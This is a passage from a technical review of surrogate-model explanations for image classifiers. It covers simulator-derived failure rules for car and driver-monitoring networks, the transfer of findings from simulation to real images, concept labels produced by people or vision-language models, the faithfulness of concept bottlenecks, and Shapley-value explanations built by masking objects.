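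For failures, activations mostly made the rules worse. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the activation patterns, the best of which matched at most 27.6% of incorrect detections. Black-box anchors gave the best failure rules everywhere except at the T-junction, with an average gain of 48 percentage points over the original failure rates. At the traffic island they reached 87.2%, while the next best method reached 73.0%. That lead is too large to be luck, because with 500 images the sampling error on 87.2% is only about 1.5 points.

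Some of the rules make sense once one knows the scene. For the merging cars, the failure rule requires a time before 8:00, when the low sun shines into the camera, along with neutral weather, a certain heading for one car and little red in the paint of another. At the traffic island, the success rule requires only that the other car's $x$ coordinate on the map be at least −198.1, which puts it more than 11 metres from the camera car. The failure rule for the same scenes also limits this coordinate, along with the 8.84-metre distance, and specifies the Pranger as the car model. Both rules therefore suggest that closeness is a problem, but only the distance condition could be checked at other locations, because the coordinate limit is specific to this one.

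The failure rules are also very narrow. With 14 equally likely car models, a rule that requires a Pranger covers at most 7% of traffic-island scenes. Even if it covered the full 7%, it would account for less than a fifth of the detector's failures there. The cut-in rule requires three particular car models and three ranges of paint colour. If the game draws models and colours uniformly, about one scene in 180,000 satisfies this rule, so the 950 training images are very unlikely to have contained any matching scene other than the one from which the anchor search started. It is impressive that the detector failed on 57.3% of new scenes built to this description, but we learn little from the rule about cut-in scenes in general.

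This narrowness explains why Kim and colleagues tested the two kinds of rule differently. They measured the precision of the success rules on the 950 held-out test images. The failure rules caught too few of the failures in those images, in some cases none, to be assessed the same way, so the researchers generated 500 new images for each failure rule. Their paper also lists the share of the feature space that each of the best failure rules covers, from 69% to 96%. These figures cannot be right as described, because one of them is for the Pranger rule.

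At the T-junction, no method found a good failure rule, and Kim and colleagues suspect that pedestrians were the cause. The game placed people close to the camera although the Scenic program specified none, and SqueezeDet often mistook them for cars. The game offers no way to remove these pedestrians and does not record them, so their effect belongs to the remainder, and two scenes with the same $z$ could get different labels depending on which pedestrians appeared. This explanation is plausible but untested. Rendering each feature vector several times and counting how often the label changes would show how much of the problem comes from such uncontrolled details. Kim and colleagues planned instead to move to simulators that give full control, such as the driving simulator CARLA.

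All these results come from a camera at one fixed position and angle for each kind of scene. A rule about close cars at one traffic island is therefore evidence only about that view of the island, and the engineer would have to repeat the procedure elsewhere to learn whether SqueezeDet has trouble with close cars in general.

### Starting from failures in real photographs

Kim and colleagues' method describes failures in scenes that a simulator has rendered. An engineer may instead have real photographs on which the system failed, with no feature vectors. For this case, *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2022) presents SEDE, a method that looks for simulator settings that reproduce the real failures and then describes those settings with rules.

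SEDE was tested, together with the sensor company IEE, on three networks that monitor drivers. Two sort pictures of a head into nine poses. The third marks 27 points on the face, and its output counts as correct if the average error is below four pixels. Each network was trained mainly on simulated images, then went through another round of training that added real ones.

SEDE first sorts the failed photographs into clusters whose members likely share a cause, by comparing heatmaps of the network's internal layers. It therefore needs access to those layers, unlike Kim and colleagues' failure rules. SEDE found 31 clusters across the three networks.

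For each cluster, a genetic algorithm searches the simulator's settings. It starts from random settings, renders them, and repeatedly recombines and alters those whose images come closest to the cluster. "Close" means that the network's internal heatmap for the rendered image resembles the heatmap of the cluster's most central photograph. The search runs in three stages:

1. Find varied images that belong to the cluster, whether or not the network fails on them.
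2. For each of these, find a similar image in the cluster on which the network does fail.
3. For each failure, find a similar image on which the network succeeds.

The near misses from the last stage help make the rules more precise. If the network fails when the head is turned by 52 degrees and succeeds at 49, a rule learner can place the boundary between those angles. In one of Fahmy and colleagues' examples, the network fails once the head has turned more than 50.34 degrees to one side, so that one eye is barely visible.

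Near misses also have a drawback. If the head tilts upwards in every failure and every near miss, the rule learner leaves the tilt out because it does not separate the two groups, even though the failure may depend on it. SEDE therefore adds back every setting missing from the rules, with the range it took among the failures. This describes the dangerous region more fully, but it also includes settings that may have nothing to do with the failure.

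The search is slow. The simpler simulator has 13 settings and takes 20 seconds per image, while the more realistic one has 23 and takes 100 seconds. The three stages together took 80 hours on average with the simpler simulator and 400 hours with the realistic one.

SEDE produced rules for 26 of the 31 clusters. In four of the other five, the search never found a simulated image that belonged to the cluster. In the fifth, it found no failures. Fahmy and colleagues suggest that the real cause may have been jewellery, which their simulator cannot draw.

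To test the rules, Fahmy and colleagues rendered 500 new images for each. For 25 of the 26 rules, the network was significantly less accurate on these images than on random simulated ones. One head-pose network was right on 87.0% of random images, but on 6.2% to 79.8% of the images that satisfied a rule, depending on the rule.

These tests used simulated images, although the aim was to explain failures on photographs. The evidence about photographs comes indirectly, from retraining. Fahmy and colleagues generated 50 images per rule, added them to the training data, and measured accuracy on test photographs. For comparison, they added the same number of random simulated images.

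| Network | Original accuracy on photographs | After adding random simulated images | After adding images from SEDE's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face points, simpler simulator | 80.1% | 77.4% | 86.1% |
| Head pose, simpler simulator | 51.7% | 44.3% | 56.2% |
| Head pose, realistic simulator | 51.0% | 55.6% | 69.7% |

The images chosen by the rules helped in all three cases, while random images did harm in two. This suggests that the rules also pick out regions that matter for real photographs. It does not show that each rule names the right features, since an image can be useful for training for many reasons. The evidence for head pose is also limited because all the real test photographs showed one person. For every method, Fahmy and colleagues retrained three times and kept the network that did best on the test photographs. This makes the results of all the retrained networks look somewhat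 better than they should, though it treats the methods alike.

### Do simulated findings carry over?

A surrogate built with a simulator approximates $f(r(z))$, the black box's behaviour on rendered images. Using it to explain behaviour on the road requires assuming that a real scene with the same features would have the same effect. Results from Fahmy and colleagues' networks cast doubt on this assumption. The face-point network was right on 43.2% of simulated test images and 80.1% of real ones, while the head-pose networks did much better on simulated images than on real ones. Different poses in the simulated and real test sets may explain part of these differences.

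Simulators can also give conflicting results for the same driving scenario. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) treats this as a routine problem and trains a classifier to predict which scenarios will produce such conflicts. The best classifier, a random forest, reached F1 scores close to or above 80%, which suggests that the conflicts are at least partly systematic. If a scenario fails in one simulator and passes in another, at least one of the results would not carry over to the road.

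A cleaner comparison uses matched pairs, in which a real photograph and a synthetic image show the same scene from the same viewpoint. In *C-DFF*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) used 2,126 such pairs from KITTI, a collection of real driving footage, and Virtual KITTI 2, which recreates the same drives frame by frame. They tested whether a model relies on the same parts of the scene in both images. Comparing outputs would not reveal a case where the model gives the same steering angle for both images but relies on the lane markings in one and the skyline in the other.

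They examined three fixed models. One predicts a steering angle, another marks the drivable area, and the third marks lane lines. For each image, they searched for a small change to the pixels that would shift the model's output towards a set target. The places where the pixels had to change most form a map of the decisive evidence. A separate program labelled each part of the scene as one of 19 concepts, such as road, car or sky, and the importance $c_k$ of concept $k$ is the average of the map over the area it covers. The difference

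$$\Delta c_k = c_k(\text{synthetic}) - c_k(\text{real})$$

is positive if the model relies on the concept more in the synthetic image. The search for pixel changes follows the model's gradients, so this is a check for a developer with access to the network.

The concepts influenced the models differently in the two kinds of image. In synthetic images, the steering model relied more on terrain, walls and sky, and less on traffic signs, trucks and buildings. The drivable-area model relied more on cars, poles and walls, and the lane-line model more on walls and sky. A surrogate fitted to the steering model using only synthetic scenes could therefore overstate the influence of terrain.

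The steering shifts were the largest, but their measurements were the weakest. In a sample of 50 synthetic images, the typical search for the steering model ended 0.40 away from its target output, while the researchers' tolerance was 0.08. The searches for the other two models came very close to their targets. The results also depend on the program that labels the concepts, which may make different mistakes on real and synthetic images.

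In *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, a follow-up published the next month, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) examined whether matching outputs are at least a rough sign of matching evidence. They used ten image generators to make synthetic versions of 96 of the KITTI scenes. They then ran the same three models on the real and generated images and compared both the outputs and the maps of decisive evidence.

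Agreement between the outputs was almost no help in predicting whether the evidence agreed. If matching outputs implied matching evidence, output agreement would have a strongly negative correlation with the distance between the maps, but the measured correlations were +0.22 for steering, −0.14 for the drivable area and −0.09 for lane lines. In 426 of 2,880 comparisons (14.8%), the synthetic image seemed faithful in appearance and output, but the evidence had shifted markedly. That is hardly more than the 13.5% expected if apparent faithfulness and shifts in evidence were unrelated.

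A weak correlation could also mean that the maps are too noisy to measure anything. To rule this out for steering, Safaei and colleagues trained two copies of the steering model. One learned to read the angle from the brightness of a small patch added to the corner of the image, and the other to ignore the patch and use the road. On 60 test images, they set the patch to match the original model's prediction. Both copies then agreed with the original equally well, but their maps differed. The patch-reading copy's map had 3.5 times as much evidence on the patch as expected by chance, and it was about twice as far from the original model's map as the other copy's map was. The researchers could not make the same test work for the other two models.

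The size of the shifts is less certain. When Safaei and colleagues repeated the comparison with plain gradient maps, the link between outputs and evidence stayed weak, but the two kinds of map agreed well only for the drivable-area model. The affected concepts also differed between the studies. On average, the generated images made the models rely less on poles and terrain, whereas in the earlier study the steering model had relied more on terrain and the drivable-area model more on poles. The synthetic images came from different sources, so a developer cannot apply one simulator's list of distorted concepts to another simulator.

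Even the outputs often differed between real and generated images. On scales where 1 means identical outputs, average agreement was 0.32 for steering, 0.45 for the drivable area and 0.12 for lane lines. Three of the ten generators produced visibly poor images, but agreement was low for the others as well. Because generated images differ from a game engine's output, these figures are not an estimate for Grand Theft Auto V.

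Kim and colleagues tested their rules only on images from the game. SqueezeDet was also trained to detect cars in that game, on 10,000 other rendered images. The rules are sound evidence about that detector in that game. To learn whether a detector on a real road also fails on close cars, an engineer would need photographs of cars, and a person or a program would have to determine each car's distance from the photographs.

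## Where do scene features come from when there is no simulator?

Without a simulator, a person or a program has to label the weather, objects and distances in each photograph. Human labeling is slow and costs money, while programs are faster but make more mistakes. Some methods instead learn features from the images, which then have to be named afterward.

### Labels from people

CUB, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, is one of the few image collections with dense hand-made labels. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) used 112 of its yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, for a total of about 1.3 million labels. They found these labels noisy and replaced them with a majority vote for each species. For example, if more than half of the crow photographs were labelled "black wings", all of them were given that label.

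This repair would harm a surrogate. All crows would have the same $z$, so the surrogate could not explain why the black box recognises one crow and misses another. The labels would also depend on the true species, which the black box has to work out from the pixels.

Labeling each image individually avoids this problem but costs more. In Koh and colleagues' other data set, radiologists had graded ten features, such as bone spurs and joint space narrowing, in 36,369 knee X-rays, and few projects can pay for labeling on that scale.

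Some random labeling errors are tolerable if the labels are used only to train a program that then labels the images. *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports that with 40% noise in the CUB labels, the accuracy of the predicted attributes fell from 96.5% to 85.4%, a much smaller loss than the noise itself.

### Labels from programs

An object detector can report which objects a picture contains and where they are. Grounding DINO, for example, takes a phrase such as "yellow beak" and returns boxes with confidence scores. The feature counts as present if any box for it scores above a chosen threshold. Segmenters, which outline regions instead of drawing boxes, also give the layout of a scene. Schmidt (2021), in *Adding Reason to the Blackbox*, used segmentation to turn each image into a graph of objects and trained a readable model on the graphs to mimic a black-box classifier.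 The readable model captured which objects occurred, which occurred together and their relative positions, though Schmidt had made the image collection for this purpose. Detectors and segmenters are not much use for fog or dusk, which have no outline.

Vision-language models can in principle measure such features. CLIP converts a picture and a phrase into vectors in the same space, and the similarity of the two vectors serves as the feature's value. Models that generate text can answer a question such as "Is it foggy in this picture?", and the probability they assign to "yes" serves as the value.

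*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compared such labels with reference labels on Shapes3d (computer-drawn objects of various shapes and colours), CelebA (celebrity faces) and CUB. The first number in the table is precision, the share of reported features that were present. The second is recall, the share of features present that the program reported. Both are averages over all features.

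| Annotator | Shapes3d | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA (asked questions) | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

Shapes3d is simple enough for a child to label, but all three programs did worst on it. Debole and colleagues suspect that its drawings look too unlike the programs' training images, since those images must have included plenty of colours and shapes. The test used a small version of LLaVA, and larger models would probably make fewer mistakes. But Grounding DINO was excellent on birds and poor on faces, so a good result on one collection is little reason to trust an annotator on another.

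### Naming what a heatmap highlights

All these annotators need a list of features to look for. *Global Interpretation of Image Classification Models via SEmantic Feature Analysis (SEFA)* (Soilis, 2020) builds the list from people's descriptions of the images. SEFA overlays a SmoothGrad heatmap on each image, and crowd workers describe the highlighted parts in terms such as "black hair" or "white shirt". Their descriptions become the columns of a table with one row per image. SEFA then uses statistical tests, rule mining and a decision tree to look for links between the columns and the model's predictions. An analyst can use the results to ask, for example, whether a pedestrian classifier associates a white bag and the absence of long hair with men.

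About 100 annotated images were enough for SEFA to reliably recover strong associations, meaning those with a Cramér's V of at least 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. For features with a V of 0.2 or below, SEFA made more mistakes as the number of images grew beyond 100. The method therefore needs few annotated images to identify the main features a classifier relies on, but it is risky to use for weaker associations.

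SEFA relies on SmoothGrad, so it does not work on a system that one can only query. It also has the weaknesses of heatmaps. Workers cannot name a cue that the map misses, and they may write "black hair" when the network responded to the hair's length.

### Features learned first and named later

A generative model can learn features from unlabelled images. Its encoder compresses each image into a few numbers, and its decoder redraws the image from them. If training goes well, each number controls one recognisable property, which a person can identify by changing the number and seeing how the redrawn image changes.

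Pan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SurroCBM*, built a surrogate on such features. It explains several black-box classifiers of the same images at once. The encoder produces one set of features for all of them, and a mask of ones and zeros records which features each classifier's surrogate may use. A soft decision tree then predicts the classifier's output from those features. Its nodes test weighted sums of features, which makes it harder to read than an ordinary tree. All the parts train together on the loss

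$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_I + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_F + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_E.$$

The first term is low when the decoder can reconstruct the image from the features. The second measures the mismatch between the trees' predictions and the black boxes' outputs. The third penalises features that depend on one another, masks that let through many features, and complicated trees. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the balance among the three terms.

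The main test used Triple-MNIST, whose images show three handwritten digits side by side. Pan and colleagues kept only images made of the digits 0, 1 and 5 and trained four classifiers to predict the first digit, whether the whole number was odd or even, whether the last two digits were equal, and the sum of the digits. SurroCBM learned six features. Raising one of them changed the third digit from 0 to 5 and then to 1, so it was named "third digit". For the classifier that predicted whether the last two digits were equal, the mask correctly let through only the features for those digits.

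The decoder can also draw new images for the black boxes to label, which gives the surrogate more training data. This raised accuracy from 93.6% to 96.0% for the first digit, from 93.9% to 95.3% for odd or even, from 88.2% to 94.5% for equal digits, and from 51.6% to 73.2% for the sum. Pan and colleagues attribute the low accuracy on the sum to its ten possible values. They also froze the features and fitted masks and trees for two new classifiers, with accuracies of 92.0% and 67.0%.

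Triple-MNIST images are very simple, and the features that mattered were the digits. Even on handwritten digits, learned features can mix properties that a person would keep separate. de Mijolla and colleagues explained a classifier that checks whether a digit contains a closed hole. One of their learned features combined stroke thickness with hole size, and another blended 7s with 9s, which slightly corrupted the explanation. On street scenes, a learned feature may not match anything a person could name. SurroCBM has an additional risk because its second loss term rewards features that predict the black boxes' outputs. A feature could become a copy of an output, and someone could mistake it for a property of the scene and give it a plausible name.

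More recent work automates the naming of features. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) describes a method that extracts features from a network's internal representation and uses multimodal language models to summarise and score them. This saves labour, but the language models' errors in interpreting the features then enter the explanation.

### Concept bottleneck models

Much of the evidence about annotators comes from the neighbouring field of concept bottleneck models, which predict named features from the image and then predict the answer from those features alone, $\hat{y} = h(a(x))$. Koh and colleagues trained such models on images with labels for both the features and the answer. Their best one misclassified 19.9% of the CUB birds, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network, but did slightly better than an ordinary network on the knee X-rays. A user can also correct a feature and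 get a new prediction, for example when a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact.

A bottleneck model differs from a surrogate in that it learns the true answer $y$ and replaces the original classifier. The post-hoc version comes closer to a surrogate because it starts from a trained network. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) keeps the network's earlier layers, which turn an image into a list of activations, and replaces the final classifier. For each feature, the method takes 50 pairs of images with and without the feature, often from another collection, and finds the direction in activation space that best separates the two groups. An image's score for the feature is its position along that direction. If no suitable images exist, CLIP can supply the direction from a phrase such as "stripes". A sparse linear model then predicts the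 answer from the scores.

This linear model is also trained to predict the true labels. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 classes, the original network was right 70.1% of the time, the version with labelled features 52.0% and the version with CLIP phrases 60.0%. On a collection of skin lesions, a version with only eight features scored 0.947, close to the original's 0.963, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Neither comparison measures fidelity, because two classifiers can be equally accurate and make their mistakes on different images. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also offer a variant that recovers most of the lost accuracy by adding a second predictor that works directly on the activations, but people can't interpret this second predictor.

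Bottlenecks can also predict well from bad features. *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) describes a bottleneck that learned its features from CLIP's scores and then predicted the gender of the celebrities in CelebA. It scored 0.99 on gender but only 0.58 on the features. A bottleneck trained on a full set of hand-made labels scored 0.96 on gender and 0.77 on the features. The usual explanation is leakage. A score for "wearing a necktie" has many decimal places, and it can carry other information about the picture that helps predict gender. According to *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), the model then relies on this information instead of the features, which undermines their interpretation.

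### Accurate predictions from random features

Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested the extreme case of features with no meaning. They multiplied the activations by a matrix of random numbers, called the results "concepts", and trained only the final classifier.

Their mathematical argument explains why this can work. Suppose the network produces a list $\varphi(x)$ of $d$ activations for each image, but these lists vary in only $m$ independent directions, which form the columns of a matrix $U$. A random matrix $P$ with $K$ rows turns the activations into $K$ meaningless scores, $P\varphi(x)$. If $K \ge m$, then

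$$\varphi(x) = U(PU)^{+}\,P\varphi(x)$$

with probability 1, where the superscript $+$ denotes the pseudoinverse, a generalised inverse for matrices that are not square. The scores therefore contain everything the activations did. A linear classifier can undo the scrambling and reproduce the original network's decision, whatever names the scores carry.

Real activations do not lie exactly in such a space, but the experimental results mostly agreed with the argument. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CUB and a synthetic dataset called Elements, accuracy approached that of the unrestricted network as the number of random features grew. Bottlenecks with named features did only slightly better than bottlenecks with the same number of random features.

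A surrogate can have the same problem when its inputs are several hundred continuous scores from a neural annotator. Together, the scores may hold enough information to predict $f(x)$ even if every score is mislabeled. A short list of yes-or-no features holds much less information, so this is less likely.

### Testing the features themselves

Schmalwasser and colleagues therefore tested the features separately from the final answer. Elements suits this because its pictures show simple objects whose shape, colour and texture are known exactly. The task was to classify pictures of a single object, such as a red striped square, into 36 classes. They trained the feature detectors on different images or labels and measured how often they were right on the single-object pictures.

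They then compared two final classifiers. One was trained on the detectors' scores and could compensate for their faults. The other applied the correct rule for determining the class from the true features, so it works only if each score measures the feature it is named after.

| What the feature detectors learned from | Agreement with their own training labels | Features right on the task | Learned classifier | Correct-rule classifier |
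|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single objects, as in the task | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Several objects, all with the feature | 100% | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| Several objects, at least one with the feature | 82% | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| Visually different images | 98% | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True labels with 25% random noise | 75% | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Labels from CLIP | 79% | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Labels from DINOv3 | 85% | 58% | 100% | 78% |
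| Labels from Grounding DINO | 74% | 85% | 100% | 4% |

With Grounding DINO's labels, the correct rule did barely better than the 2.8% expected from guessing. The learned classifier was nearly perfect in every row, so its accuracy did not reveal this problem.

The two measures of feature quality do not always agree. Detectors that were right 70% of the time supported a correct-rule accuracy of 99%, while others that were right 85% of the time supported only 4%. In the first case, the scores were probably still in the right order, but the cutoff between yes and no had shifted. In the second, a picture of a single object lacks most of the features, so a detector that rarely reports anything can be right most of the time and still be useless. Grounding DINO did struggle to find the features.

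### Detectors trained on a different collection

The first four rows of the table all use true labels, so the failures there come from the images. A detector for stripes that learned from abstract patterns was right on other abstract patterns and often wrong on a striped square. Statisticians call this covariate shift: the feature means the same thing in both collections, but the pictures differ. Schmalwasser and colleagues apply a known bound on the resulting error,

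$$J_{\text{task}} \;\le\; J_{\text{aux}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\hat{d} + \Omega + \lambda.$$

$J_{\text{task}}$ is the detectors' average error on the images of interest, and $J_{\text{aux}}$ is their error on the kind of images they learned from. The term $\hat{d}$ measures how much the network's representations of the two collections differ, and $\Omega$ accounts for the limited number of samples. $\lambda$ is the lowest combined error that a single detector of the same type could reach on both collections. Schmalwasser and colleagues treat $\lambda$ as negligible, which assumes that one detector could do well on both.

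Training another classifier to tell which collection an image came from gives an estimate of $\hat{d}$. If this classifier misclassifies a fraction $\varepsilon$ of images, then $\hat{d} \approx 2(1 - 2\varepsilon)$. Guessing gives 0, meaning the collections look alike. Perfect separation gives 2, which adds 1 to the bound. The bound then guarantees nothing, because an error rate cannot exceed 1 anyway.

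The estimate is more useful for choosing between collections, and it needs no feature labels for the images of interest. On Elements, it had a correlation above 0.9 with the detectors' actual loss of accuracy. On real photographs, Schmalwasser and colleagues compared CUB with Broden, a general collection of labelled visual concepts, after matching features such as "bill" and "beak". The correlation was above 0.85, but the comparison has only four pairings, two of which pair a collection with itself.

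An engineer who trains a fog detector on holiday photos and applies it to dashboard footage can test in an afternoon whether a simple classifier can tell the two sets of images apart. If it separates them easily, the fog labels need checking by hand.

### Systematic and random label errors

Labelling the images of interest with a vision-language model avoids the shift between collections but introduces the model's mistakes. The harm depends on the pattern of these mistakes as well as their number. Schmalwasser and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs "boat" wherever an image contains the texture of water. A detector trained on these labels learns to detect water, even though it is labelled "boat".

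The condition for avoiding this follows from how a linear detector learns. At its best fit, the detector's remaining errors, measured against its training labels, have no linear relation to any of the activations. For the same detector to be the best fit to the true labels, its errors measured against those must have no such relation either. Subtracting one requirement from the other leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\tilde{a}_k(x) - a^*_k(x))\,\varphi_j(x)\bigr] = 0$$

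for every feature $k$ and activation $j$, where $\tilde{a}_k$ is the machine's label and $a^*_k$ the true one. In words, the labelling errors must be uncorrelated with what the network represents. The "boat" errors break this condition because they occur exactly when the activations for water are high.

Random errors do far less damage. If every label has the same chance of flipping, and that chance is below one half, the detector's estimated probabilities move towards one half but do not cross it. In the table, detectors trained on true labels with 25% random noise got 98% of the features right, while those trained on CLIP's labels got 56%.

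Schmalwasser and colleagues also measured directly whether labelling errors correlate with the activations. For CLIP, DINOv3 and Grounding DINO, the correlations were statistically significant both on Elements and for the first 50 attributes of CUB. Randomly flipped labels showed no such pattern. The CUB result is a little less certain because the errors were counted against human labels, which Koh and colleagues had found noisy.

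The average size of the correlations is a poor guide for choosing an annotator. On Elements, it was 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3. Schmalwasser and colleagues conclude that Grounding DINO is preferable by this criterion, yet its labels led to the 4% in the table.

### From a wrong label to a wrong explanation

A surrogate explains the black box in terms of the annotator's labels, so an error in the labels becomes a false statement about the black box. Suppose a classifier of holiday photographs responds to water, and the annotator labels a boat wherever there is water. The surrogate's explanation will then be that the classifier responds to boats. The surrogate will still predict the classifier's outputs very well on new photographs, because the annotator makes the same mistake there.

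Random errors also do more harm here than in the bottleneck experiments, where the noisy labels were a training target and the detector could average them out. When a surrogate takes the labels directly as inputs, the errors are not averaged out. Suppose a car detector misses 40% of cars in fog and 10% in clear weather, half the pictures are foggy, and the annotator gets the weather wrong at random a quarter of the time. Among pictures labelled foggy, the detector misses $0.75 \times 40\% + 0.25 \times 10\% = 32.5\%$ of cars, and among those labelled clear it misses 17.5%. The surrogate therefore estimates the effect of fog as 15 percentage points when it is really 30. If headlights are usually on in fog and the annotator spots headlights reliably, the surrogate will attribute some of the missing effect to the headlights.

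The most useful precaution is to label a random sample by hand and check where the annotator goes wrong. Errors that are more common when the black box gives a particular output are the most dangerous, because the surrogate will learn them as if they were part of the black box's behavior.

The same hand-made labels can also improve the annotator. In their 2026 paper, Debole and colleagues start with 40 labelled images and work up to 340, which is between 0.7% and 7% of the training images, depending on the collection. A Gaussian process, a statistical method that infers a label from similar examples and estimates its own uncertainty, spreads these labels to the remaining images. It measures similarity with CLIP's vectors, and people label the features for which its estimates are most uncertain. On Shapes3d, feature quality rose to 0.91, on a scale where 1 is perfect, from 0.57 for the best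 of three methods without human labels. It rose from 0.42 to 0.67 on skin lesions, from 0.58 to 0.69 on CelebA, and from 0.79 to 0.82 on CUB. Most projects can collect a few hundred labels, but an annotator of faces that scores 0.69 still makes enough mistakes to put false claims into a surrogate.

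## How can one image's prediction be explained by the objects in it?

Someone who asks why a classifier labelled a photograph "pickup" usually wants an answer about the objects in it, such as the truck, the child beside it and the house behind. A local surrogate can give such an answer if its inputs record which objects are present. The original photograph's feature vector is then a list of ones, and each perturbation is a copy of the photograph with some objects removed. The copies need no annotation, because whoever makes them knows which objects they removed. Making the copies is hard, because no simulator can redraw a photographed street without the truck.

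### Shapley values

*Explain Any Concept* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2023) used the Segment Anything Model (SAM) to find the objects in an image. SAM outlines objects without a list of things to look for, but it doesn't name them, so the reader has to recognise what each region shows. The method then masked different combinations of regions, ran the classifier on each masked image, and scored each region by its Shapley value.

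Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the $n$ objects in the image, and the winnings $u(S)$ are the classifier's probability for its original label when only the objects in the set $S$ are visible. The Shapley value of object $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\binom{n-1}{k}^{-1}\sum_{|S|=k,\; i\notin S}\bigl(u(S\cup\{i\})-u(S)\bigr).$$

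The bracket is the change in the probability from adding object $i$ to $S$. The formula averages this change over all sets of the same size, then over all sizes.

Suppose a photograph contains a dog and a sledge, and the classifier labels it "husky" with probability 0.90. The probability is 0.50 with only the dog visible, 0.30 with only the sledge, and 0.10 with neither. Adding the dog raises the probability by 0.40 if the sledge is absent and by 0.60 if it is present, so the dog's Shapley value is the average, 0.50. Adding the sledge raises it by 0.20 without the dog and by 0.40 with it, so the sledge's value is 0.30. The two values sum to 0.80, the difference between the probability with both objects and the probability with neither.

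Used as a linear surrogate, these values correctly predict $0.10 + 0.50 + 0.30 = 0.90$ for the full picture. For the dog alone they predict 0.60, but the true value is 0.50. The error arises because the dog and the sledge together raise the model's output by more than the sum of their separate effects, and a weighted sum can only include that extra amount in the individual weights.

Objects or patches can also duplicate each other's evidence. In an example from *LIMEtree* (Sokol and Flach, 2020), LIME assigned weights of about 0.41 and 0.33 to the two most important patches of a dog photograph. With only the higher-weighted patch visible, the network gave its original label a probability of 77%. Adding the other patch raised that probability by only four percentage points.

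### A surrogate inside the explanation

Exact Shapley values require the classifier's output for every combination of objects. An image with $n$ objects has $2^n$ combinations, so ten objects need 1,024 masked images and twenty need about a million. Sun and colleagues therefore sampled combinations at random, but scoring one image directly with the classifier, a ResNet-50, still took more than 24 hours.

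Training a small surrogate for each image reduced the time needed to compute the Shapley values to about four minutes. In the surrogate, a small network takes the list of visible regions and predicts the internal features that ResNet-50 would compute from the masked image. An unchanged copy of ResNet-50's last layer then turns these features into a prediction. ResNet-50 only has to label enough masked images to train the surrogate, which then replaces it when computing the Shapley values.

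Copying the classifier's last layer greatly improves the surrogate's explanations. On ImageNet, their insertion score was 81.8 out of 100 (higher is better) with the copied layer, and 50.4 when the surrogate had to learn its own. A plain linear surrogate scored 78.1 and took 36 seconds. An auditor who can only query the classifier can't copy its last layer and would do better with the linear surrogate, although Sun and colleagues describe their method as model-agnostic.

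Kong, Gong and Wang (2024), in *LCE*, object to using this extra surrogate. Their method, which explains classifiers of breast ultrasound images, is set to use few regions, so it can compute the Shapley values from the classifier itself and avoid the faithfulness lost by using a surrogate. The argument is sound for images with about ten regions and becomes stronger as computers get faster. But their experiments don't measure how much faithfulness the surrogate loses, because their method also differs from *Explain Any Concept* in how it finds the regions.

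Kong and colleagues also found that the insertion score favours large explanations. On a public ultrasound collection, *Explain Any Concept* had the best score, 0.87, because its explanations showed almost the whole image. When the researchers adjusted the scores to penalise large explanations, it came last with 0.18, compared with 0.51 for LIME.

People preferred the object-based explanations. Sun and colleagues showed six graduate students explanations from eight methods for 200 photographs, with three students judging each photograph. For 184 photographs, at least two of the three chose the same explanation as the most understandable, and for 137 of those it came from *Explain Any Concept*. A whole train is easier to recognise than scattered patches, but this preference does not show that the students understood the classifier any better.

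### Taking an object out of a photograph

*Explain Any Concept* hides objects by masking them, so it has the same trouble with unnatural images as superpixel methods. Even the colour of the mask can change the result. Sokol and Flach hid all but one patch of a photograph that a network had labelled "Eskimo dog" with 83% probability. When they filled each hidden patch with its average colour, the network still gave "Eskimo dog" 77%. When they used black, the probability of "Eskimo dog" fell to 9%, and "Siberian husky" got 59%. In an ultrasound study, the classifier labelled an entirely black image "benign" with 96% probability. Masking a tumour in black could therefore add evidence for a benign diagnosis, so Kong and colleagues, who ran the study, used random noise instead.

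Generative editing replaces the object with plausible background. Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, tried this with LIME, filling in the missing superpixels with a neural network called LaMa. In one photograph, the superpixels didn't quite cover three rose hips, and LaMa reconstructed the rose hips from the edges that were left. Widening the hole by a few pixels solved the problem. Without this precaution, a surrogate can assign low importance to an object because the inpainting put it back.

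Lindl and colleagues compared the altered images with real ones, using a standard measure of distance between the features that a network extracts from each set. The distance was 6.7 for images filled in by LaMa, 30.5 for LIME's usual average-colour patches and 56.5 for an older generative model, so generated content isn't always more natural than a flat colour. Explanations made with LaMa were slightly less repeatable than ordinary LIME's. Over ten runs per image, agreement on the ranking of the top ten patches averaged 0.852 with LaMa and 0.889 with ordinary LIME, where 1 means identical rankings. Lindl and colleagues suggest that this is partly because how LaMa fills one hole depends on which other patches are missing.

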